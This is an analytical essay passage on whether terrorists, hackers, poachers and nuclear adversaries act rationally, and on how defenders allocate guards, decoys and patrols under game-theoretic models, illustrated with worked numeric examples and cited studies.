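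The size of the change can also indicate how reliably a group chooses the option it values more. Suppose a group values a hijacking at 3 and a kidnapping at 2, and metal detectors reduce the value of a hijacking to 1. Under the noisily rational rule with λ = 1, the group would choose hijacking 73% of the time before the detectors and 27% after. With λ = 0.2, the figures would be 55% and 45%. A large shift therefore suggests fairly reliable choice, but only if the analyst has some independent idea of how much harder the detectors made hijacking.

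Attackers also seem to take money and lives into account. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller cite research that found Palestinian suicide attacks cost about $150 on average, and suicide attacks worldwide killed about four times as many people as other attacks. But groups used them mostly when no other method was viable. If a group counts its attackers' lives as a loss, it makes sense to keep such attacks for targets it can't reach in any other way.

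Suicide attackers almost by definition don't act in their narrow self-interest, unless they expect a reward after death. Men whose attacks had failed told interviewers that they had acted for their cause and not for the benefits their families would receive. This doesn't make them irrational in the first sense, because a person can choose a suitable means to something he values more than his life, as a soldier does when he throws himself on a grenade to save his friends.

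The test of rational expectations is the hardest to apply, because nobody can check whether a bomber has gone to paradise. Caplan suggests that people often hold comforting beliefs without evidence but abandon them when acting on them would require a large sacrifice, which he calls "rational irrationality". A sympathiser may sincerely believe that martyrs go to paradise, since the belief alone requires no sacrifice, and still find reasons not to volunteer. The theory fits the fact that sympathisers vastly outnumber bombers. Bombers are the exception, because they keep the belief even when acting on it means death.

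### Suicide attackers and their organisers

The Israeli psychologist Ariel Merari and his colleagues interviewed and tested 15 Palestinians who had set out on suicide missions and survived, 14 organisers of such missions, and 12 men imprisoned for other political violence. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller report that most of the failed attackers were easily influenced by others, especially those in authority. They had low self-esteem, avoided conflict and coped badly with ordinary decisions. Six of the 15 showed suicidal tendencies, and nobody in the other two groups did. The organisers were much better at coping and planning.

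Robert Brym and Bader Araj objected that these men had failed and were in prison when Merari's team met them, and either fact might explain their depression. Men who went through with their attacks may also have been different. A sample of 15 people is too small to establish what is typical of suicide attackers, but the findings count against the idea that all of them calmly weigh their lives against their cause.

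Given these results, it matters whose rationality a model describes. An organiser who sends a suggestible young man to a well-guarded checkpoint may be choosing a very effective means, whatever the young man is thinking. A planner who wants to know which checkpoint is at risk should therefore model the organiser. The threat of prison also matters more to an organiser who expects to be alive the next day than to an attacker who expects to die. In *Deterring Terrorism*, Trager argues that deterrence can work even on fanatical terrorists, contrary to the common view.

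Emotion can also influence organisers' decisions. Laboratory studies of ordinary people suggest that anger makes them more optimistic and more willing to take risks, and that fear has the opposite effect. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller propose that models should include these effects. Suppose a planner can choose between an attack that will certainly do 60 units of damage and one with an even chance of doing 100 or nothing. If his utility equals the damage, he prefers the certain 60 to the gamble's average of 50. If anger makes him value damage at its square, the certain attack is worth 3,600 and the gamble averages 5,000, so he chooses the gamble.

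Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller say they found no direct evidence of how well terrorists estimate probabilities and had to rely mainly on indirect evidence throughout. It is also unclear how long anger lasts in someone who spends a year planning an attack. Their suggestions are reasonable guesses about how the standard assumptions fail, but a modeller would still need evidence about the particular group.

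### Groups that work against their own cause

Most models assume that terrorists want political change. Abrahms (2008), in *What Terrorists Really Want*, calls this view the strategic model and identifies three assumptions behind it: terrorists have fairly stable political goals, compare the likely political results of their main options, and choose terrorism when they expect it to achieve more than the alternatives. He describes seven common patterns that he thinks contradict these assumptions.

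The first is that terrorism rarely achieves its stated aims. *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (Abrahms, 2006) found that groups that mostly attacked civilians systematically failed to get the policies they wanted. The later article reports that none of 28 well-known terrorist campaigns achieved their stated policy goals by attacking civilians. Yet groups carry on for decades, and some continue after governments have resolved their original grievances.

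According to Abrahms, terrorism is more common in countries that allow peaceful protest, and groups often turn to it at the start of a campaign, not as a last resort. They also tend to reject compromises that would give them much of what they say they want. Most attacks make no sense as bargaining because nobody claims them, and a government can't give in to a demand if it doesn't know who is making it. By Abrahms's count, unknown attackers carried out 64% of attacks worldwide after 1968, and about three-quarters of those after September 2001.

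The last two patterns raise doubts about whether the goals are sincere. France's Action Directe moved between opposing Israel, nuclear energy and the Catholic Church. In the mid-1980s, the Tamil Tigers mostly killed members of other groups fighting for a Tamil state, rather than the government forces they were supposed to be fighting.

Abrahms thinks terrorists are rational people who mainly want close ties with their fellow members. On this view, members reject a settlement because it would end the group, and change their political programme when the old one no longer keeps the group together. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller cite interviews and population studies that partly support him. Many recruits were unmarried, widowed or out of work, and members often knew little about their organisation's political goals.

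Defenders of the strategic model reply that Abrahms has defined political success too narrowly. *The Strategies of Terrorism* (Kydd and Walter, 2006) describes five ways a group can use violence to send a message: wearing an enemy down, intimidating a population, provoking a government into overreacting, spoiling a peace process, and outbidding rival groups for support. Some of Abrahms's patterns fit these strategies. A group that attacks during peace talks may want the talks to fail because it expects a better settlement later, and a group that destroys its rivals may want to lead the movement when it wins.

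In Staniland, Chenoweth and colleagues' *What Makes Terrorists Tick* (2009), a published exchange with Abrahms, critics say that he "overreaches". They argue that a strategic view can explain all seven patterns if one also considers what happens inside groups. Even a group whose members all have consistent preferences can behave inconsistently. Suppose three leaders decide by majority vote among kidnapping, bombing and a ceasefire:

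| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader A | Kidnapping | Bombing | Ceasefire |
| Leader B | Bombing | Ceasefire | Kidnapping |
| Leader C | Ceasefire | Kidnapping | Bombing |

Two of the three prefer kidnapping to bombing, two prefer bombing to a ceasefire, and two prefer a ceasefire to kidnapping. Whatever the group is doing, a majority would rather do something else, and an outsider could easily mistake this for a lack of real goals. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller, like most modellers, treat an organisation as one decision-maker because many such organisations have a military hierarchy. This assumption is safer when a single commander gives the orders.

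The record of failure is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each campaign had a 10% chance of success, there would be about a 5% chance that 28 independent campaigns would all fail. A small chance may be enough for people who think every other method is hopeless. Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth found that non-violent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones in the twentieth century, which suggests that other methods were often better. But a group of twenty people who can set off a bomb can't organise a general strike, so they may learn little about their own options from the success rates of mass movements.

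Abrahms has a good answer to some of this. He later argued in H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum on international security, that studies using different methods agree that terrorism makes governments less likely to bargain, because it strengthens politicians who oppose concessions. If so, groups that attack civilians to win concessions are wrong about how governments will respond. They could choose their means rationally and still fail Caplan's test of rational expectations if they keep making the same mistake. But if a group has failed for thirty years, someone in it has probably noticed that the attacks don't win concessions.

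### Biases in computer attackers

Researchers can hire hackers to attack an imitation company, whereas asking volunteers to plan bombings would be unethical. In *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, professional "red teamers", who test organisations' security by attacking it, spent two days doing this. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, by Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, reports that 138 took part. Some worked on a network containing decoy machines and others on one without. Within each group, the researchers warned only some participants that there might be deception.

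*Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) reports that decoys and warnings about them both made it harder for attackers to reach real targets. Attackers who believed that the network was deceiving them expressed more confusion, self-doubt and frustration. These results don't show that the attackers were irrational, because a rational attacker who can't tell a decoy from a real machine will also waste time on decoys, and one who has been warned about decoys should check more carefully.

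The evidence that attackers are biased comes from studies of how they reason. In *Are Cyber Attackers Thinking Fast and Slow?*, Gutzwiller, Ferguson-Walter and Fugate (2019) examined what a small group of red teamers said aloud as they worked, and found signs of confirmation bias, in which people favour evidence for what they already believe, and anchoring, in which a first impression has too much influence. *Exploratory Analysis of Decision-Making Biases of Professional Red Teamers* (2024) also found confirmation bias in data from a larger study, along with framing effects, in which people respond differently to the same facts when the wording changes. Framing effects suggest that attackers' preferences are inconsistent, while confirmation bias and anchoring mainly suggest that their beliefs are inaccurate.

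ReSCIND, a research programme run by IARPA, a US government agency that funds research for the intelligence services, has tried to use such biases for defence. For one of its projects, Beltz, Chen and colleagues ran three rounds of experiments with 61 skilled participants, reported in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025). Each participant spent two eight-hour days trying to steal data from a simulated small business with 38 machines, 13 of which lay on the path to the most valuable targets. In two of the rounds, the researchers tried to set off particular biases by planting "triggers", such as accounts whose names falsely suggested administrator powers.

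In the main comparison, attackers on the network without triggers aimed about 68% of their commands at machines on the path, compared with about 50% on the network with triggers. Attackers on the network with triggers also made less progress and set off more security alerts. The difference in progress was barely statistically significant, and most participants got no further than the second of twelve stages. The control group did the exercise about three months before the group it was compared with, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

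It is less clear that bias caused the difference. One trigger was a file, apparently left by an earlier attacker, that mentioned login details for a protected account. Beltz and colleagues classed trying these details immediately as biased, and a slower technical attack as more rational. But suppose the details have a 10% chance of working, take one minute to try, and would save two hours. Trying them saves about eleven minutes on average, so it is the better choice unless setting off an alarm would have serious consequences for the attacker. Results for the individual triggers were also mixed. The misleading account names did not noticeably increase attackers' use of administrator accounts, and closing an attacker's session did not noticeably increase how often people reconnected.

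Carney, Hans and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies*, used data from the same project to look for a preference for known over unknown probabilities. In Daniel Ellsberg's classic example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn, whether the bet is on red or on black. No single estimate of the second urn can justify both choices, because preferring the first urn for red implies that fewer than half the balls in the second are red, and preferring it for black implies that fewer than half are black. An attacker may show the same preference by choosing familiar software over a custom program that might be easier to break into.

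Using their model, Carney and colleagues found strong signs of this aversion in about 15% of 1,583 observations from 29 participants. They call the work preliminary, partly because they had no established values for the model's settings. They also note that participants faced no real penalty for getting caught, so they had little reason to fear the unknown. The other experiments share this limitation, and people who are careless in an exercise might be much more careful if a mistake could send them to prison.

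Other studies of attackers' biases have similar weaknesses. *Evidence of Cognitive Biases in Capture-the-Flag Cybersecurity Competitions* (2025) criticises earlier work for using small samples and artificial settings, and for looking for biases after collecting the data. Professional testers are also not criminals, although they use many of the same skills. The experiments make it very plausible that human attackers have the biases found in other people, but they do not yet show how much a defender gains by exploiting those biases.

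### Whether any behaviour could count as irrational

Abrahms explained terrorists' apparent failures by attributing a different goal to them. A critic could object that this method can make any outcome look rational. If a group fails to win independence, one can say its members wanted companionship. One can also say they wanted excitement if they quarrel, or wanted to die if they are all killed. Armstrong and Mindermann proved the general point that behaviour alone never rules out a goal that would make it rational.

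Korsgaard argues that if a person's end is whatever his behaviour is best suited to, he can never choose the wrong means, so calling him rational says nothing about him. Ordinary observers make a simpler version of the same mistake. Cato Unbound's *Does Terrorism Really Pay Politically?* (2010) describes research by the psychologist Edward Jones, who found that people infer intentions from outcomes. For example, when a boy's mother shuts the door and the room becomes quieter, he assumes that she wanted quiet. Someone who reasons like this about a bombing that leads to a crackdown will conclude that the bombers wanted the crackdown. Sometimes they do, since provocation is one of the terrorist strategies Kydd and Walter identify, but the crackdown alone doesn't show it.

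Adding a new goal is legitimate if it leads to predictions that could turn out false. Some people spend years on an education and then blow themselves up, which seems hard to explain. Azam (2010), in *Why Suicide-Terrorists Get Educated, and What to Do About It*, builds a model in which rational people would do this. He designed the model to produce this behavior, so the fit is only weak support for it. But the model also implies conditions under which economic development and repression would reduce terrorism, and other researchers can check those.

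Testing whether an attacker chooses suitable means requires evidence of the goal that is independent of that choice. Letters between leaders, an organisation's accounts or interviews with former members can provide it, although each has biases. Talibova and Wayne (2017), in *Do the Means Match the Ends*, propose a test that uses groups' declared aims. They predict that groups with limited aims will try to wear a government down, while groups with sweeping aims will try to provoke it. If tactics were unrelated to declared aims, either the assumption of rationality would be doubtful or the declared aims would be false. Abrahms's theory that members mainly want companionship needs a similar test. If it is right, members should leave when their friends do, even if the cause is winning.

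Consistent preferences are easier to test because the tester doesn't need to know the agent's goal. If a burglar picks a jeweller's over a bank one week and does the reverse the next, with nothing changed, no fixed ranking explains both choices. In practice, something has nearly always changed, such as the guards, the burglar's debts or what he has learned. Experiments like those with hired hackers can hold these things constant, but researchers using records of real crimes seldom can.

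Researchers can test whether people's beliefs are accurate by asking them for estimates and comparing these with what happens, as they have done with young offenders and the risk of arrest. They can test whether people act in their own interest by looking at what they give up. But self-interest can't be tested if "interest" covers anything a person cares about, because a bomber who dies for his cause then counts as selfish.

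Milton Friedman argued that we should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. This is a fair defence of using Becker's model to estimate the effect of extra police, but not of using the strategic model to decide whether to negotiate with a group, because the group's response depends on whether its members want the territory or one another's company. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller, who want more realistic models of terrorists, say it is still unclear whether such models would predict attacks better.

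## Choosing defences against a rational or irrational attacker

Planners have to post guards before researchers have established how rational attackers are, so they rely on a guess about how an attacker will choose. In an attacker-defender game, the defender allocates protection, and the attacker observes the allocation and then picks a target. Planners can use the game to work out how much worse a defence performs if the guess behind it is wrong. Security agencies have used these games to randomise protection at airports, at ports and on flights. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, note that most of these systems assumed a perfectly rational attacker. In their experiments, other models, including models of noisy choice, better fitted the behaviour of the people who played the attacker.

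### Where goals, intentions and motives enter

The game represents the attacker's goals as payoffs. The modeller assigns high payoffs to crowded places if the attacker wants to kill, or to banks if he wants money. Most of these games don't represent his intentions or motives separately. None of the studies below measured either, so the next two points are analysis rather than findings.

An attacker who has already settled on a plan may be slow to respond to a new defence. In a game-theoretic model, the attacker sees the guard move and immediately compares all the targets again. But if Bratman is right that people do not readily reconsider their plans, a burglar who has spent a month studying one jeweller's shop may still go there a week after the jeweller hires a guard. The guard may have an earlier effect on burglars who have not yet chosen a shop. Attacks may therefore not fall in the first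 month even if the guard is a useful defence.

Motive helps to predict what an attacker will do if a defence deters him from his first target. Suppose one man wants to break into a jeweller's shop for money and another because he hates the jeweller. Their payoffs for that shop could be identical. Once it has a guard, the thief may try another shop, while the man with the grudge is more likely to go to the jeweller's house. A modeller who has listed only shops as targets will miss this, even if the payoffs are accurate.

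### One guard and two targets

Suppose a defender has one guard and two targets. The guard is at A with probability c and otherwise at B. The attacker knows c but not where the guard is tonight. He gains 10 at A or 4 at B if the target is unguarded, and −2 if the guard catches him. His expected gains are

at A: 10(1 − c) − 2c = 10 − 12c

at B: 4c − 2(1 − c) = 6c − 2

These are equal when c is 2/3, and each target is then worth 2 to him.

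If the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, c = 2/3 is her best choice, and her expected loss is 2 whatever he does. Because their interests are directly opposed, his mistakes either help her or make no difference, so she risks nothing by assuming that he is rational.

In practice, the defender's losses seldom match the attacker's gains exactly. B might be a hospital's generator, which is worth little to a thief and a great deal to the hospital. Suppose the defender loses 10 if he attacks A, 20 if he attacks B, and nothing if the target is guarded. The attacker's payoffs have not changed, so he is still indifferent between the targets at c = 2/3. But the defender now cares which one he picks, because she expects to lose 3.33 if he picks A, 13.33 if he picks B, and 8.33 if he picks at random.

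Modellers conventionally assume that an indifferent attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour. They justify this on the grounds that she could lower c very slightly to make him prefer A. At c = 0.65, for example, A is worth 2.2 to him and B is worth 1.9, so a perfectly rational attacker goes to A and she loses 3.5. But a difference of 0.3 has little effect on a noisily rational attacker with a λ of 1. He goes to B about 43% of the time, and her expected loss is 7.54.

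She could instead guard against any choice he might make. Her losses at the two targets are equal when 10(1 − c) = 20c, which gives c = 1/3 and a loss of 6.67 whichever target he attacks. If she plans for a noisily rational attacker with λ = 1, the best c is about 0.53 and her expected loss is about 5.16.

| Chance that the guard is at A | Attacker picks what is best for him | Noisily rational, λ = 1 | Picks at random | Always picks B |
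|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 3.33 (if ties go her way) | 8.33 | 8.33 | 13.33 |
| 0.53 | 4.70 | 5.16 | 7.65 | 10.60 |
| 1/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

Compared with the top plan, the middle plan increases the defender's loss by 1.37 against a perfect attacker and reduces it by 3.17 against a noisy one. Choosing it still depends on a guess about the attacker's λ. If λ is below about 0.28, she would lose less by guarding against everything.

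A more rational attacker can be less dangerous. If the defender knows λ and chooses her best defence, she loses 5 against an attacker who picks at random, about 6.3 when λ is 0.3, 5.16 when λ is 1, and close to 3.33 when λ is very large. A partly reliable attacker is the hardest to plan for, because she can steer a reliable one towards A, where he does less damage, and can leave A open to one who ignores her defences completely.

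All this assumes he has watched long enough to know c. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that in a broad class of these games, including this one, the defender's best plan against an attacker who has watched her is also an equilibrium plan against one who hasn't. She would still choose c = 2/3, but he would attack A only two-thirds of the time, making her expected loss 6.67. If he always attacked A, she would keep the guard there. Human attackers may also misjudge what they have seen. The same paper cites experiments in which people attacked after limited observation. The most successful defence allowed for their anchoring on a first guess about where the guards would be.

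### How much ties can cost

The standard solution tends to produce ties like the one in the worked example, because the defender keeps moving protection towards the attacker's preferred target until several targets are equally attractive to the attacker. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, measured the effect in a simulation where the defender chose where to put decoys in a network of 16 machines, with weaknesses taken from real software.

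The standard plan left five machines tied. Under the usual convention about ties, the defender expected to lose 76.9 points, but she lost about 77.4 against noisy attackers. Plans designed for a noisy attacker did better in all 36 combinations of assumed and true λ, but by only 0.03 to 0.49 points. When Rahman and colleagues scored the same weaknesses with an older version of the rating system, the tied machines differed much more in their value to the defender. Under the standard plan, she then expected to lose 63.1 points but lost about 80. With a plan designed for a λ of 2, she lost 65.5 against an attacker who had that λ.

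The plan for noisy attackers also performed well against most simulated attackers whose mistakes followed a different pattern. It did worse than the standard plan mainly against attackers who usually or always picked the single target that the standard plan expected, and only by 0.12 to 0.24 points. No people took part, so the simulations show how much a wrong assumption about attackers can worsen a defender's results, but not how often such assumptions are wrong for real attackers.

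### People in the attacker's place

For *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) had 547 people play 11,102 games. In the basic version, three guards protected eight targets, and players could see the reward, the penalty and the chance of meeting a guard at each target. Most players were workers from an online marketplace for small jobs.

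Players did not seem to multiply rewards by probabilities, as expected utility requires. A simple sum predicted their choices better:

score = −9.85 × chance of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

The penalty is a negative number, and players chose targets with higher scores more often. Adding ten percentage points to the chance of a guard deterred players about as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points. Predictions from this rule were statistically compatible with what players did in 51% of 100 test games, compared with 8% for the ordinary noisily rational rule.

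The researchers then recruited 27 current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. In all 22 games, a defence based on the simple sum did better against them than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker, and the difference was statistically significant in 19. Nguyen and colleagues had selected games in which the competing defences differed, so the advantage would probably be smaller in a typical game. On the ordinary rule, the experts' λ was 0.91 and the online workers' was 0.77. An expert was about 2.5 times as likely to pick a target as one worth a point less, and a worker about 2.2 times, so expertise helped only a little.

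The defender can also avoid modelling the attacker's mind. Pita, John and colleagues proposed a method called MATCH in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, which limits how much more she can lose when the attacker makes a mistake. In its basic form, a choice that is worse for him by some amount can be worse for her by no more than that amount. In the game with one guard, this gives a c of about 0.46. She loses 5.42 if he picks A and 9.17 if he picks B, so B is 3.75 worse than A for both of them. Against the online workers, Nguyen and colleagues' defence did significantly better than MATCH in 13 of 22 games and worse in one. Against the experts, it did better in only six games and worse in three, with no clear difference in the other 13.

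Some errors in a model of the attacker would never change where the defender puts her guards, so accuracy is not quite what she needs from the model. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) trained models to improve the defender's results instead of their own accuracy. On the data from Nguyen's players, these models generally protected targets better than models trained to predict, by as much as 33% in one setting. The exception was the eight-target version with fewer than ten games to learn from, where they had no advantage.

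Models learned from behaviour can also fail badly at the start. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues had people play poachers in a park of 25 squares with nine rangers, over five rounds spread across several weeks. In the first round, with no data, the rangers guarded against the worst case. From the second round on, they used models fitted to what the players had done. In the second round, every existing model did worse than continuing to guard against the worst case. On one map, a leading model scored −5.26 and the worst-case plan scored −0.18.

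One cause was that players had so far seen only a narrow range of patrols, and more data of the same kind would not have helped. Another was that players learned from experience. After a successful attack, about 75% chose a similar square in the next round, compared with about 52% after a failure. Kar and colleagues built a model that allowed for both problems, and it scored −0.10 in that second round. This score was barely better than the worst-case plan's, but the model avoided the heavy early losses, which would matter a great deal when protecting real animals.

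### Poachers in Uganda

Rangers in Ugandan national parks have recorded snares and other signs of poaching for years, so researchers can test these models on real poachers. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes the game-theoretic approach as "only partially successful" on data from Queen Elizabeth National Park. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015) used 40,611 observations from the same park, including 655 attacks, and found that a method that assumed no formula for the poachers' choices predicted the number of attacks at each place better than a sum like Nguyen's.

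In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, Kar, Ford and colleagues compared 41 models for predicting poaching, using data from 2003 to 2015. One model derived from the noisy-choice rule sometimes predicted with near certainty that 80% of the park would be attacked. Decision trees, which sort places by simple questions about things like terrain and distance, did significantly better and required no assumption about what poachers were trying to maximise. When rangers followed the decision-tree system's predictions for a month, they found signs of illegal activity at ten times the usual rate, including a dead elephant and a store of ten antelope snares.

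A one-month test without a comparison group is weak evidence, and how much people find depends on how hard they look. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) describes a later five-month test at Murchison Falls in which the researchers did not tell rangers which areas the model predicted to be risky. The rangers still put more effort into those areas, presumably because they knew the park.

Predicting where poachers go is different from knowing how they will respond to a new patrol. In *Game Theory on the Ground*, Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020) studied square-kilometre areas of both parks from 2010 to 2016. They controlled for current patrol effort, since rangers who walk further find more snares. In the year-by-year analysis, the odds of finding poaching were about 26% lower with an increase of one standard deviation in the previous year's patrolling. They were about 40% lower with the same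 increase in earlier detections, which usually meant that rangers had removed snares.

The poachers were very unlikely to have been responding to the rangers themselves, since only 111 of 89,491 patrol observations in Queen Elizabeth National Park were sightings of poachers. But a poacher would notice a missing snare. The effect was stronger over a year than over one or three months, which could be because poachers stuck to their plans for a while or because they were slow to find out about the patrols.

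Xu and colleagues found that poaching was more likely in areas next to those where rangers had earlier found it, and they conclude that deterred poachers moved nearby. This is plausible, and it resembles the substitution among terrorists. But poaching might have been spreading through the district for some other reason, so the evidence for displacement is weaker than the evidence for deterrence.

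### When the motive is unknown

A defender often doesn't know what the attacker wants. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller describe models that assign the attacker several possible sets of payoffs and revise the probability of each set as he acts. For an attacker who is prepared to die, they suggest giving more weight to benefits for his cause than to the loss of his life.

In the game with one guard, suppose the attacker may instead be a saboteur who gains 4 at A and 10 at B. At c = 2/3 he will go to B, and the defender will lose 13.33. If both types of attacker choose perfectly and ties are broken in her favour, she should keep c at 2/3 when she thinks the probability of a saboteur is below one in three, and lower it to 1/3 when she thinks it is above. She can therefore choose her defence without knowing the attacker's motive exactly, as long as she can judge which side of one in three that probability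 is on.

An attacker's mistakes can help the defender learn his motive. Suppose she sets c at 1/2 and doesn't know how much he would gain at A. If he always chooses what is best for him, he will go to A every time the gain is above 4, so she can't tell a gain of 6 from a gain of 10. If his λ is 1, he will go to A about 73% of the time for a gain of 6 and 95% of the time for a gain of 10. With enough attacks, she could estimate the gain from how often he goes elsewhere. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) calls this advantage "the Blessing of Bounded Rationality" in its subtitle. But she has to know λ, because a careless attacker who wants something badly behaves like a careful one who wants it less.

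### The price of pessimism

Guarding against everything can increase the defender's losses, even though it seems cautious. When c is 1/3, a defender who does this loses 6.67 to a perfectly rational attacker, when she might have lost only 3.33.

Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024), in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, looked for a similar drawback in a simulated network of 50 computers. One program learned to spread ransomware, which locks computers until the owner pays, and another learned to stop it. The researchers trained one defender against an attacker that could see everything the defender saw, and another against an attacker that could see only the machines it controlled and their neighbours, which is closer to real life.

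The defender trained against the all-seeing attacker did worse on average than the other defender over 500 trials in each setting. It used the most expensive response, restoring a machine to its original state, for 42% of its actions, compared with 33% for the other. It had apparently learned to limit the damage from a likely defeat, so it missed chances to win.

Galinkin and colleagues tested how much a defender loses by overestimating an attacker's knowledge, not his rationality. Part of that loss also came from the training, because the pessimistic defender settled early on a poor strategy, and the longer it trained, the worse it did. A plan that really minimised the greatest possible loss, like c = 1/3, would at least guarantee a limit on that loss. But a defence trained against an attacker whose knowledge is overestimated may provide neither that guarantee nor good everyday results.

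### Betting on a system's failure

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if they make no assumptions about how it will behave. It may lie, break down, or spend a lot of money to cause trouble. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some may be traitors. Protecting a system against Byzantine participants is difficult and expensive, so designers of cryptocurrencies often assume instead that participants are rational and will break the rules only if they profit from it. The designers then try to make breaking the rules unprofitable.

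Ford and Böhme (2019), in *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems*, argue that this saving is an illusion if anyone can join anonymously. Their argument makes three assumptions:

- The system is open, so nobody can find and punish an attacker.
- The system is not the largest economic power in the world, so someone outside can raise as much money as it is worth.
- The system really relies on rationality, meaning that some loss-making behaviour would break it or make it more likely to break.

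An attack that loses money within a currency can still be profitable for an outsider who first bets against the currency on another market. Suppose the attack costs £1 million, brings in nothing within the currency, and has a 30% chance of making its price collapse. The designers' reasoning that no rational participant would try it leaves out the bet. If the bet pays £5 million after a collapse and nothing otherwise, it is worth £1.5 million on average, so the attacker expects to make £500,000, ignoring what it costs to place the bet. The attack can be unreliable as long as he knows that a collapse is more likely than other people think, and he knows this because he is planning the attack.

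The attacker looks irrational to the designers because he is throwing away money inside their system. They misjudged his payoffs by counting only what he could win or lose in the currency and ignoring what he could win or lose elsewhere. A manager who thinks nobody would burn records that could be returned for a reward makes a similar mistake.

Ford and Böhme call their argument an informal sketch and accept several limits. It may not apply to a closed group whose members have signed contracts, or to a national currency whose users must prove who they are, because courts and police can then make an attack unprofitable. It also fails if people need rewards only to join and mostly behave honestly afterwards. In practice, the attacker must find people who will take the other side of a large bet without guessing why he wants it, which is easier for a big, widely traded currency than for a small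 one.

Their recommended alternative is also less secure than it sounds. They concede that nobody seems able to build a system that works when every participant is Byzantine. Classic designs require more than two-thirds of the participants to be honest, which is also an assumption about behaviour. An outsider rich enough to bet against the currency might also be rich enough to buy or bribe his way past that threshold. The argument is a good reason not to rely on rationality in an open system, but it also casts doubt on any other assumption about how strangers will behave.

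### The advantage of seeming irrational

In the games so far, the attacker acts and the defender tries to limit the damage. If threats are involved, the attacker also has a reason to care whether the defender thinks he is rational. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that being obviously rational can be a disadvantage. If a kidnapper is obviously rational, for example, the family may doubt that he would really kill his hostage. Someone who seems unable to weigh the consequences is also hard to threaten.

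Suppose a man walks into a shop with a bomb and demands 10 from the owner. If the bomb goes off, it will kill him and cost her 100. If she is sure that he is rational and wants to live, she can refuse. If she thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that he would set it off, paying costs her less on average. A rational attacker can therefore gain by appearing irrational.

A robber who feigns madness can overdo it. If the shopkeeper thinks he might set the bomb off even after she pays, paying protects her less. She should pay only if doing so lowers the chance of an explosion by more than ten percentage points, so he has to seem mad enough to carry out the threat and sane enough to keep the bargain. Once shopkeepers know that rational robbers put on an act, they learn little from the muttering, and they may all do better by making it known that they keep no cash.

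Schelling also described how a rational person can make a threat that would be mad to carry out on purpose, which he called the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government may be unable to convince anyone that it would deliberately start a nuclear war over a distant city, but it can let a crisis continue in which war might start by accident. If each day carries a 1% risk, thirty days carry a risk of about 26%. The threat works only if the other side understands the risk and wants to avoid it, so the opponent must still be reasonably rational.

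### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence relies on rationality more than airport patrols do. A state threatens retaliation so terrible that no rational opponent would attack. Chatham House, a London research institute, published an essay arguing that leaders in a crisis may not be rational enough for this to work. It cites framing effects and people's tendencies to favour their existing beliefs, refuse low offers in the ultimatum game, and treat very unlikely events as impossible.

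Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people typically avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they face a loss, a framing effect that the essay states the wrong way round. This matters in a crisis, because a leader who expects to lose power may gamble on an attack that he would never consider in calmer times. Chatham House gives the example of an isolated leadership, such as North Korea's, that might prefer using nuclear weapons to losing power. But that preference need not be irrational, just as Japan's leaders were not irrational to go to war in 1941.

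The fact that no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, which defenders of deterrence often cite, is weaker evidence for deterrence than it seems. If the risk of nuclear use had been 1% a year, the chance of going eighty years without it would still be about 45%.

Harrington and Downer, in *Homo Atomicus*, accept that people are often irrational but doubt that psychology can do for nuclear strategy what it has done for economics. They examine four reasons for assuming rational actors:

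- The model is advice about what people should do. Evidence that people make mistakes does not change what the best choice is.
- People act rationally in special circumstances, when the stakes are high and they have time and expert help. Careless errors are then less likely.
- Competition removes the irrational, as bankruptcy removes badly run firms. Nuclear war is too final to work this way.
- Individual mistakes cancel out on average. Economists can correct this assumption when many people lean the same way, but the average is no help to a strategist when one decision could start a war.

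Strategists can use only the first two reasons, and psychology has the least to add to these. Biases found in individuals also may not carry over to the decisions of states. Harrington and Downer suggest that strategists might gain more from strengthening their assumption of rationality than from questioning it, though they acknowledge that wider psychological insights could help, especially with terrorists and isolated states.

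Harrington and Downer make a strong case against predicting a president's next move from experiments on students, but a weaker one for assuming rationality, because high stakes do not guarantee time to think. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, as Chatham House recalls, the US Navy dropped depth charges on Soviet submarines without realising that they carried nuclear weapons. Harrington and Downer themselves mention Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 had to judge within minutes whether a warning of incoming American missiles was real, and correctly decided that it was false. Psychologists could not have told the Americans what he would decide, but a government that expects officers like him to make mistakes can give them more time or require a second person to agree.
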